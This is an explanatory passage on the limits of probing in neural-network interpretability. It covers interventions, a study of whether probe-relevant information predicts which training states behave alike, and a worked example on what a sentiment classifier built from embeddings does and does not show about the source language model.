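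Lampinen and colleagues point out that interventions solve only part of this problem. Researchers tend to intervene on directions they have already found by looking for strong signals. These experiments can confirm that the model uses a prominent feature, but researchers may never test a less prominent one that matters just as much.

A failed probe can't prove that a system isn't using a piece of information. Homomorphic encryption is an extreme example. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted data and get an encrypted result without decrypting anything in between. Every step depends on the data, yet no simple readout would find the data in the intermediate values. Trained networks are unlikely to work this way, since such calculations are too slow for many practical uses.

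### Predicting behaviour and matching models

Wang and colleagues also found that a property can stay decodable while the output changes. Early in training, a language model's predictions come to resemble plain word frequencies, then move away from them. In the two Pythia models, the resemblance was closest at steps 256 and 128, but probes for the frequency of the current token continued to do well until the end of training, at step 143,000. The probes' scores therefore did not reflect the change in the output. However, the probe and the output comparison concern different tokens, and the models may still use frequency, along with other information, to make better predictions.

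Even information that predicts a model's behaviour may not show which models will behave alike. In *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, Truong (2026) studied small transformers learning modular addition. The paper counts two saved copies of a network as being in the same training state if they respond alike to a disturbance during training. The disturbance was a brief tripling of weight decay, which pushes the weights towards zero. The response was the change in test loss 500 steps later, relative to an undisturbed copy.

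Responses were highly reproducible. At 500 steps, differences between saved copies accounted for 93 percent of the relevant variance, and chance in the continued training accounted for the rest. Truong summarised each copy with 15 numbers describing its weights, activations and gradients. Within a training run, these numbers predicted part of the variation in response that weight size and current losses did not explain, with a correlation between 0.33 and 0.46 on runs left out of the fitting.

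The next test used the same 15 numbers to match copies from different runs that would respond alike. Adding them to the basic measurements reduced the difference in response between matched copies by 16.1 percent. Truong compared this with a placebo that kept whatever the 15 numbers shared with the basic measurements and shuffled the rest between runs. The placebo did at least as well in 30 percent of trials, so the reduction is not good evidence of a match.

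A linear readout can ignore numbers unrelated to the response, but those numbers can dominate the distances between copies and spoil the matching. It is unclear whether this happened in Truong's experiment. The successful test was within runs and the failed one was between runs, so the numbers may instead have represented different things in different runs. The measured signal would also have needed to be nearly eight times as strong for the test to detect it reliably. And Truong disturbed the training, not the 15 properties themselves, so the study cannot show whether the response depends on them. It does give a reason to doubt that two models will behave alike just because a probe works equally well on both.

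### A worked example with sentiment

Suppose developers use contrastive training and mean pooling to turn a language model into an embedding model. Logistic regression on the embeddings correctly labels 94 percent of new film reviews as positive or negative, compared with 85 percent for word counts. The embeddings are useful for sorting reviews like these. The table shows what the result implies about the source model.

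| Claim about the source model | Does it follow? | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive training can turn it into a model whose embeddings separate positive from negative reviews | Yes | None |
| Its original training contributed to the result | No | Give the same contrastive training to a copy with random starting weights |
| Its activations encode sentiment | No | Fit a linear probe to the source model's own activations, using reviews in which sentiment is unrelated to topic and length |
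| A single activation contains the sentiment of the whole review | No | Probe the last token alone |
| Later layers read the sentiment | No | Copy in activations from a review with the opposite sentiment and measure what later layers add |
| What the model writes next depends on the sentiment | No | Make the same change and check whether the continuation turns from praise to complaint |
| Another model whose embeddings score 94 percent handles sentiment in the same way | No | Run all of these tests on both models |

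If the developers had only averaged the source model's activations, without further training, the probe would show that the average encodes sentiment, but not whether any single activation does.

For the tests that copy activations, the two reviews should differ as little as possible, for example "the acting was superb" and "the acting was dreadful". A control should copy activations from a review that differs in something else, such as the actor's name. If copying one token's activation has no effect, the model may still be getting the sentiment from other tokens, so the next step is to copy several at once. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction is a less reliable test, because Sadeghi and Becker found that the best direction for probing is often not the best for steering.

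A poor result from the embedding would be just as hard to interpret. *Polarity Classification with Multitask Learning Syntax Augmentation* (2026) found that training a model to classify sentiment can partly erase grammatical information it had learned earlier. This happened in a version that received the grammatical relations separately, so it did not have to encode them. Contrastive training might likewise remove sentiment information that the source model encodes well, and only a probe on the source model's activations would reveal this.
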